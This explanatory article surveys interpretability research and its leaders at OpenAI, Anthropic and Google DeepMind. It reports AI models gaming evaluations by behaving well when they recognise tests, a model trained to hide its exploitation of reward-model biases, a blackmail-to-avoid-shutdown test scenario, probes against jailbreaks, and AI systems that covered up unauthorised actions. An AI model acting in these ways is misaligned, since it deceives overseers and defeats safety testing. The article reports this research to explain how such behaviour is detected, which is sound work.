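# Who has led interpretability research at the frontier AI labs

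## What interpretability teams study, and the first team at OpenAI

Chris Olah led the first interpretability team at OpenAI until December 2020. He then co-founded Anthropic, where Josh Batson and Jack Lindsey later joined him in leading interpretability research. Neel Nanda leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. Engineers set up a neural network as a calculation with a very large number of adjustable numbers. Training on examples adjusts these numbers until the network gives the right answers, so nobody writes the rules it uses to recognise a dog or translate a sentence. Anyone with access to the trained network can look up every number in it, but there is no accompanying explanation of what the numbers do.

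An activation is a number, or a list of numbers, that the network computes while processing an input. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and researchers can record its activation for each input. A feature is a pattern of activations that represents one concept a person can recognise, such as a curve or a dog's head. A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that carries out a step of computation. In an image model, for example, neurons that respond to wheels, windows and car bodies might feed into a neuron that responds to whole cars. Olah's team worked in mechanistic interpretability, the branch in which researchers try to reverse-engineer a network's computations part by part.

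Researchers also use tools that don't require a full account of the circuits. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property, such as harmful intent in a request. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs to change its behavior. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns to split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then study those features instead of the original neurons.

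### From Google Brain to Circuits

Olah came to the subject without a university degree. In 2012 he took a Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people $100,000 to go straight into research or business. He spent four years at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, building tools to visualise what networks respond to. He was second author on the 2015 launch of DeepDream, a program that exaggerates whatever patterns a network detects in a photograph. He helped found Distill, the online journal that later carried much of his OpenAI work. He was OpenAI's interpretability lead until December 2020. These details come from the introduction to *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a podcast interview published by 80,000 Hours in 2021.

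The OpenAI team was called Clarity. Its main project was Circuits, a series of articles that began in March 2020 with *Zoom In*, by Olah, Nick Cammarata and four others. The team closely studied one network, InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 that was small by later standards but good enough at classifying images that it was worth studying how it worked.

The central claim was that a person can work out the network's algorithms from its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one neuron affects another. Olah said in the 80,000 Hours interview that his team understood some parts of a network well enough to write the weights by hand. He also reported what he called universality: the same features, and even the same circuits, form in networks with different designs and training data. If that holds generally, researchers can apply what they learn from one network to others, which matters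 because the method is so slow.

Olah acknowledged that scale was the obvious weakness. The largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models at the time had hundreds of billions. He thought large models might be easier to interpret in some respects, that recurring patterns would shorten the work, and that people might pay for a lot of human labour if the stakes were high enough.

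His best hope for safety was that researchers would understand a powerful system completely and could be confident that it was not lying or manipulating anyone. Failing that, they might understand one part of it, such as its social reasoning, well enough to tell when it was being manipulative. If that failed too, they might still catch some problems some of the time, which would give them a chance to start over or at least to learn how common such problems were.

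### The neuron for cats and cars

Some neurons in InceptionV1 fitted the programme badly because they were polysemantic, meaning that each responded to several seemingly unrelated things. The best known is 4e:55. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes the early description of it: "one neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". Polysemantic neurons make circuits harder to trace. If a later neuron takes input from 4e:55, the weight between them does not show whether the network is using evidence of a cat or of a car.

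Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. In a layer with only two neurons, for example, every state is a point on a plane, and two features can each have their own direction, at right angles to each other. Three features can share the plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one of them is active at strength 1, a reading along either of the others gives cos 120° = −0.5, and the next layer can discard negative readings. When two are active together, each reads at only half strength, so the arrangement suits features that seldom appear in the same input, such as cats and cars in photographs. The drawback is that each neuron now takes part in several features, which makes it look polysemantic. Layers with hundreds of neurons have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions.

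Olah's team also had a circuit that seemed to show the process happening. Cammarata recalls in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and Olah found it in 2019. A car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they took this to mean that the network was storing the car signal there for later layers to recover. It was the only such circuit they published and the only one Cammarata ever saw.

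If the superposition hypothesis is right, reading neurons one at a time is a poor way to understand a network, and researchers must first separate the overlapping features. Sparse autoencoders, which Olah's later team at Anthropic did much to develop, are meant to do this.

Results from language models supported the same conclusion. In 2023 Cammarata started a project at OpenAI to automate the reading of neurons. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in the older GPT-2 and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to guess the neuron's activation on each word of other text. Explanations scored well if the guesses tracked the real values. Cammarata writes that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Press accounts usually round this to 2%.

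### Cammarata's re-reading

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup. In his essay, which drew wide attention from 15 October 2026, he withdraws the conclusion he had helped establish. He argues that researchers misread the classic polysemantic neurons, and that current tools let people understand most neurons in modern models directly.

His criticism is partly of the older methods. Olah's team had used feature visualisation to see what a neuron responded to. In this method, a program adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to maximise the neuron's activation. The fullest press account of what went wrong is *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, published by the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网. InceptionV1's training photographs include many cats and dogs, so the program tends to add whiskers and fur to its images whatever the neuron responds to. Cammarata's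 team constrained the program to stay close to the activations that real photographs produce. They also looked at what drives the neuron most strongly negative, which earlier work had mostly ignored.

On this evidence, 4e:55 detects a V shape. It is activated by the pointed face of a fox, flames, the tapering front of a car and the spray from a fireboat. Round things, such as balls, wheels and round faces, reduce its activation. The flames and the spray are stronger evidence than the cats because they show that the V-shape account also covers images with neither a cat nor a car. Anyone can find some resemblance between two objects after the fact.

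Cammarata's team also switched off parts of the car-to-dog circuit and followed the signal. 雷峰网 reports that the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera squarely and look the same on both sides. Cars and dogs both do that in photographs. The superposition account requires a later neuron to recover the car from the combined signal, and Cammarata adds that none does.

He blames much of the remaining mess on InceptionV1's design. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense to the original team. When he retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. To test what happens when neurons run short, he cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch, according to 雷峰网. Superposition would predict ten jumbled neurons, but the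 ten that formed were legible, though broader, with one curve neuron covering what ten detectors for different angles had covered before. This is good evidence about curves but weaker evidence about cats and cars, because this early layer deals largely in simple shapes, and related shapes would be expected to merge there under any account.

Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" instead of superposition. In his account, a neuron first responds to one thing, then during training comes to respond to others that develop from it. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended by responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would call it polysemantic.

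The figures for large language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model. A neuron there can take positive or negative values, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that the numbers depend on the cut-off for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing. They also can't be compared directly with the 1.7% from 2023, because that project scored how well an explanation predicted a neuron's activations, in a much older model, whereas the audit counts how many jobs each pole has.

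### The replies

Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had praised the essay and that an OpenAI researcher had called it a "major moment in scientific history". Specialists outside Goodfire were less enthusiastic. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises several of their responses, which MIT Technology Review gathered.

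Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Cammarata himself calls it a working hypothesis. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because labeling what a neuron responds to is much less than explaining how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much such combinations matter.

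Nanda called the work interesting but said it doesn't significantly change the big picture of interpretability. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), he also thinks the work stretches the word "readable" too far.

Goodfire published its technical evidence on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), which studied a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used the descriptions to judge whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is fairly easy, since a rough idea of the topic would often be enough.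 The descriptions also work best for a neuron's strongest activations, and Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) provided an outside check on the sparsity result. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) rose about twentyfold. So even if every one of those neurons is interpretable, a full explanation of a single prediction gets longer as models grow, which gives some support to Hilton's side of the argument.

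Cammarata's side got support from a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it looks like another cat-and-car neuron. But in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", which is the Gospel author's name and the first word of the tool's name, John the Ripper. Across the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

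Superposition could still occur elsewhere in a language model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) doubts that neurons use it, because the interference would create too much noise. But she expects something like it in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to, where the need for compression is greater. If she is right, a tool such as the sparse autoencoder could still be necessary for the residual stream, even if Cammarata is right about neurons.

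For safety work, the practical question is whether neurons work better than existing tools. Shone and Dunlap (2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*) tested neurons in open-weight models, with no extra training. The neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

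## Anthropic: Chris Olah, Josh Batson and Jack Lindsey

After leaving OpenAI's Clarity team, Olah founded Anthropic with Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, and several other former colleagues. Amodei recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that they made interpretability central to the company's work. They also shifted their interpretability research from image classifiers to language models.

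### Who leads what

Anthropic (2026) called Olah a co-founder when he spoke at the Vatican in May 2026, at the presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. Soon afterwards, The Executive Brief described him as "interpretability research lead" in a profile titled *The atheist billionaire who told the Pope AI can't self-govern*.

Batson and Lindsey were both at Anthropic by January 2025, when *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) listed them as co-authors with Anthropic affiliations. By the end of that year Lindsey had a team, which Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers called "Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). That is a rival lab's description and may not match his formal title, but Lindsey announced the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability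 team in December 2026. Batson's role is less clear from the public record. Olah, Batson and Lindsey all co-wrote the 2025 paper that introduced circuit tracing, according to the citation in Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, but authorship doesn't show who managed whom.

### Olah's aim and Amodei's deadline

Olah's long-term aim was to understand most or all of a model's mechanisms, which researchers now call ambitious interpretability. He argued for this in a 2023 essay, *Interpretability Dreams*. He saw superposition as the main obstacle. If researchers could separate the overlapping features and list them all, they could start to make claims about everything a model might do, including in untested situations.

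This matters for safety because passing a test doesn't prove that a model will never deceive people. With a full list of features, a researcher could look for any mechanism that produces deception. A partial list is much less useful, since it might omit the dangerous mechanism. In 2024 the team used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the team had found about 3% of them at most.

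In 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the eventual tool to a brain scan. Researchers would scan a model for tendencies to lie or seek power and for weaknesses that users could exploit to get around its safeguards. They would then retrain the model and scan it again, as a doctor checks whether a treatment is working.

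His forecast was more cautious than his goal. He would bet strongly on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but he also thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He seems to have chosen the 2027 goal based on when he thought the tool would be needed. That goal is also less ambitious than Olah's, because a tool could detect most problems while leaving most of the model unexplained.

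### Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025 the team published two companion papers. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues described a method called circuit tracing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues used that method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are present at one point in a network, but not how one feature leads to another. The team therefore trained a related tool, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's layers of neurons from their inputs, using the same kind of features as a sparse autoencoder. Researchers can then follow the computation through these features instead of the neurons.

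They ran the model on one prompt at a time and recorded which features became active. They fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on earlier words, at the values from that run. They also added a correction for the transcoder's errors, so that the imitation gave the same output as the model. With the attention patterns and the correction fixed, they could calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one. The result was an attribution graph, a diagram of influences running from the words of the prompt to the next word of the answer. The researchers removed the weak links, grouped similar features by hand and tested the resulting explanation by suppressing or boosting features in the original model.

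In Amodei's example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas activates a "Dallas" feature, which activates a "Texas" feature. "Texas" and "capital" together then activate "Austin".

The best-known example is a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku completed it with a line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", were already active at the end of the first line, rather than only when the model reached the end of the second and needed a rhyme. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they put in a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". These interventions are the main evidence for planning, because the "rabbit" feature could have been active without affecting what the model wrote.

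Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful graph explains only one answer to one prompt. Because the method holds the attention patterns fixed, it also doesn't explain how the model determines which words to attend to. Amodei acknowledged that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand. He expected a model to contain millions and hoped automation would help find the rest.

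### Training a model to describe activations

By May 2026 a group that included Batson and Lindsey had trained copies of a model to put its activations into English, without needing a circuit diagram (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the original method while on Anthropic's fellowship programme.

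A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation from partway through the model and writes a few short passages describing it. The reconstructor predicts the activation from that text alone. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the researchers can't grade the text directly. They grade the reconstruction instead, assuming that a description contains much of the activation's information if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it.

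Training starts with a warm-up. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads snippets of text and summarizes what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of each snippet. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. When the researchers skipped this stage in early experiments, some runs collapsed into garbled text, even as the reconstructions improved.

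In the main stage, the two parts learn together. The verbalizer writes descriptions of an activation, and reinforcement learning rewards it more when the reconstruction error is smaller. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions to predict the original activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scored the result as 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the error from always guessing the average activation, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1 and the constant guess scores 0. Scores were typically 0.3–0.4 after the warm-up and reached 0.6–0.8 by the end of training.

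This reward doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The two parts could in principle end up using a private code, such as one that stores information in the order of the sentences. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information appears to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

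They also went back to the carrot couplet with the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the two activations to steer the model. Opus 4.6 then stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", but the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines came out muddled. The description had therefore captured something that affected the rhyme, though less precisely than circuit tracing had in Haiku.

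### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to check Opus 4.6 for safety problems before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one of these conversations, the verbalizer's text described the user as a native Russian speaker. This description appeared before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

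The researchers guessed that somebody had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. Training on these examples would teach a model to look for hints of a user's "real" language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is the most convincing case in the audit because the finding confirmed the explanation independently of the NLA.

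In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. An attribution graph supported this account. References to deception appeared in the text only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

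The audit also looked for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well only because it has spotted the test, its developers learn little about how it will behave in ordinary use. In one test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined and expressed no suspicion in its written reasoning in that run, but the NLA text included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

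Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLA text showed signs of evaluation awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding, although the model never voiced suspicion. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and under 1% on real conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data.

To get these percentages, the researchers read 50 randomly chosen points in each response and counted the response as aware if the text at any of them referred to a test. The percentages would have been different with 25 or 100 points, so they don't estimate how often the model believed it was in a test. On the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model openly expressed, probably because the 50 points often missed the sentence in which the model expressed it.

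Comparisons between conditions are more reliable. The NLA measure rose when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model towards believing it was in a test, and fell when they steered it the other way. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real requests, the measure fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

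### The auditing benchmark

For a more controlled test, the researchers used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training text included documents about an invented University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate and lower scores to answers that told people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

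An AI agent then investigated the model. To win, it had to find the common cause of the odd behaviour, which was that the model had learned about these biases and was exploiting them. Agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools, and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable improvement. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, the model included chocolate, and the agent read that the NLA text at that point mentioned known reward-model biases.

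This is an improvement over the earlier tools, but an auditor that misses the motive at least 85% of the time is still far from reliably detecting most problems. The NLA also didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual quirks. When agents could search the collection of text that contained the invented study, a plain search worked well and the NLA added nothing. It helps most when the cause of a problem is rare in the data or when no particular document is responsible, and Anthropic expects real cases may often be like this.

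The main limitation of NLAs is that their explanations contain invented details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The researchers can catch such errors by checking the original text, but they have no such check on claims about the model's reasoning. They therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and try to confirm them with other methods. The verbalizer is itself a language model, so it may also infer things that aren't in the activation. A model may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour planted in it.

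NLAs also take a lot of compute to run. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it reads, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. This rules out continuous monitoring of a large model during training. NLAs also don't show which algorithm a model is using, which circuit tracing was meant to do.

### Lindsey's change of priorities

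Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had "shifted substantially" over the past year. Its main focus had been full reverse-engineering, a long-term aim. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that monitoring models by reading what they write may become harder. Developers rely heavily on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more reasoning stays in the activations, safety teams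 will need tools that read them.

Another reason is that there are now real incidents to explain. Lindsey says that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation led it to act. His team has put significant effort into answering such questions. He also argues that researchers need to understand how training generalises, because alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

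For these reasons, the team is now developing ways to detect misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words, and is tracing unwanted behaviour back to its causes. Lindsey's group had already done related work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering the model to make it less aware that it was being evaluated.

The team still does basic science on how models think and generalise, but it no longer insists on starting from the smallest parts. One example is the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. It estimates how small changes in an activation would affect the model's later output, averaged over many texts. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described in *Circuits Updates* a version that discards the noisiest of these readings and more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. This version needs only one fixed calculation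 per layer, so it should take far less compute to run than an NLA, although they present the result as preliminary.

The change brings the team closer to Amodei's goal than to Olah's. The work is aimed at finding problems, and results 6 to 18 months after December 2026 would come between mid-2027 and mid-2028, around or just after Amodei's deadline. Olah hoped to be able to claim that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, which this work would not support. It is closer to the last fallback he described in 2021, in which researchers catch some problems some of the time.

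Lindsey is the only named author of the update, though he writes as "we" on behalf of the team. Batson worked on NLAs, which are part of the newer kind of research, but that doesn't show whether he or Olah agrees with prioritizing it over full reverse-engineering.

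## Google DeepMind: Neel Nanda

Nanda's team changed direction after spending most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which proved less useful than it had expected.

### How Nanda came to lead the team

Nanda studied at Cambridge and did several research internships before joining Anthropic, where he worked under Olah on reverse-engineering language models. He then worked independently. In February 2023 the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023) reported that he was about to join DeepMind's language model interpretability team.

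Nanda expected to be an individual researcher at Google DeepMind. In a 2025 interview, he told 80,000 Hours that the team's lead, whom he did not name, unexpectedly stepped down a few months after Nanda arrived, and that Nanda gradually took over. If he joined on schedule, the handover began around the middle of 2023.

Nanda was 26 at the time of the interview and had mentored about 50 people, several of whom now work at frontier AI companies. He does most of his mentoring through MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced ones. Some of the team's best-known results began as MATS projects. MATS's profile *Neel Nanda* lists him as the leader of the DeepMind team. Arthur Conmy, who worked with him on sparse autoencoders, moved to Anthropic in June 2026.

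### Why he gave up on full understanding

Olah's work on image models first persuaded Nanda that people might be able to understand a network completely. Nanda was further encouraged when he studied the weights of a small network that had learned modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock) and found that it was using trigonometry.

In effect, the network had learned on its own to turn each number into an angle and add the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is 2 o'clock. Because cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, the network can compute the sine and cosine for each number separately and then combine them with simple operations.

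Nobody has come close to doing the same for a whole large language model. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team lists several reasons besides superposition. One is self-repair, in which other parts of a network partly compensate when researchers switch one part off, so the experiment doesn't cleanly show what that part did. Another is that sparse autoencoders always leave some of the activations unexplained. Larger ones find new concepts in this remainder but show no sign of eliminating it. The team guesses that networks contain some clear structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers have made progress on the clear structure but very little on the rules of thumb.

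Nanda told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that he used to see a low chance of interpretability being "an incredibly big deal" and now sees a high chance of it being a "medium big deal". His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, wrote more bluntly that the most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

### The test of sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Nanda's team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They used "downstream task" to mean one that people can describe and score without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step towards understanding models, they should already help with some such task.

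They tested whether a probe could detect a user's harmful intent from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open-weight models. The probe had to work even when the prompt contained a jailbreak, text designed to get past the model's refusals. The researchers also put harmful text inside innocent requests, such as a request to count its words, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by spotting alarming vocabulary.

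The training set had 4,046 examples. The most important test used 3,850 prompts from different datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent requests that hadn't appeared in training. This matters because a monitor that recognises only familiar jailbreaks is of little use.

Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to do well on the new prompts. An ordinary linear probe takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation, so it can easily learn accidental patterns in the training data. A probe limited to a few SAE features seemed more likely to pick out the relevant concepts.

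The opposite happened. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training data and held-out prompts of the same kind, and 0.999 on the new ones. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features did well on the training data and on held-out prompts of the same kind, but distinctly worse on the new ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

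The researchers then trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. On the new prompts, performance fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and by 0.039 with those given extra training, so the SAEs were losing some of the information the task required.

SAEs did help the researchers clean their data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. It worked because only the harmless examples included questions. The researchers removed several accidental differences like this, which probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-wrote, showed that simpler methods could find similar flaws in datasets.

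One task on one model can't show that SAEs are useless. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. Or the SAEs might have learned the right concepts badly, which better training could fix. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell which. They said their own result alone would not have been enough to change course, but other groups had also reported disappointing results from using SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them. The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority but keep SAEs as one tool among others. They also suggested that the field had over-invested in SAEs.

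*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 study, supports that decision. It tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Nanda's team had spent months in 2024 improving reconstruction scores, and this result suggests that a good score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

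Nanda still thinks SAEs are good at suggesting explanations that nobody had considered. His main example is an experiment by Sam Marks at Anthropic, in which teams of researchers competed to find a hidden goal in a model and a team with an SAE won. Nanda's team acknowledges that some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated search of the training data. In Anthropic's 2026 auditing benchmark, SAEs did not reliably help AI agents, which weakens the case for using SAEs even to suggest explanations.

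### Probes as monitors

The other finding was that linear probes worked very well, and they're also cheap to run. Nanda points out that a monitor that doubled the cost of running Gemini, Google's main AI model, would double the budget Google needed for it. A probe adds little to the cost because it uses activations the model has already computed.

When 80,000 Hours asked whether probes had detected harmful intentions in an AI 99.9% of the time, Nanda said that people would probably be more impressed by this than they should be. The probe detected that the *user* wanted something harmful, which is much easier than detecting that a model is plotting something. It worked because a model still registers that a request is harmful during a successful jailbreak. The jailbreak stops that information from leading to a refusal, but a probe can pick it up earlier in the network.

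An AUROC of 0.999 also doesn't mean that a probe would catch 99.9% of attacks in use. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and a probe wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it would raise about ten false alarms for every real case. Google would therefore still need a second check on flagged requests. And as Nanda says, attackers had not yet had much chance to look for prompts that fool probes.

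DeepMind formed a separate subteam to put such methods into products. The subteam aims to make models safer in production by working directly with their internals, according to the recruitment notice *The GDM AGI Safety+Alignment Team Is Hiring for Applied Interpretability Research*.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Nanda's favourite example of useful interpretability came from Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one.

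Lindsey's team used steering to counter this. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes the method as almost embarrassingly simple. The researchers recorded the model's activations on two prompts, one along the lines of "you're in a test" and the other "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted one set from the other. The difference gave them a direction for "this is a test", which they subtracted from the model's activations during the safety tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%.

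A simple method was enough because the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to change. SAEs are meant to find concepts without labels, but here a single pair of contrasting prompts supplied the label, and SAEs did no better. The researchers also didn't need to know how Sonnet recognised tests, only how to weaken the effect. Writing more realistic tests, the obvious alternative, is hard because the model can recognise text written by a language model, which rules out most of the easy ways to make them.

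The 8% does not measure how Sonnet would behave with real users, because the steering only partly removed the problem. The direction may also have included some concept related to bad behaviour, in which case the steering itself caused some of the misconduct. Nanda's team doubts this but says researchers must check for it. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without bringing out any blackmail, so a model's silence about being tested is weak evidence about what is influencing it.

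### The pragmatic vision

In December 2025, Nanda's team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its guiding aim. It would instead choose problems by how much they mattered for making sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, arrives safely. The team considers AGI within two to five years likely enough that it especially values work that would be useful by then. Current models also show behaviour that researchers could previously only speculate about, such as recognising when they are being evaluated.

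The team starts with a "North Star", a goal that would clearly help with safety but that nobody can test directly yet. It then picks a proxy task that it can measure on today's models and that should track progress towards the goal.

One example is a MATS project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang. Their North Star was to control what a model learns from flawed training data when nobody can remove the flaw. For the proxy task, they tried to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. Several methods failed, but they succeeded by finding the directions in the activations that corresponded to the unwanted concept and removing them during training. Anyone can check the result by testing whether the finished model still follows the cue.

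A proxy can mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model when it writes "I should lie now". Such a detector might score perfectly on a benchmark and miss any deception that mattered.

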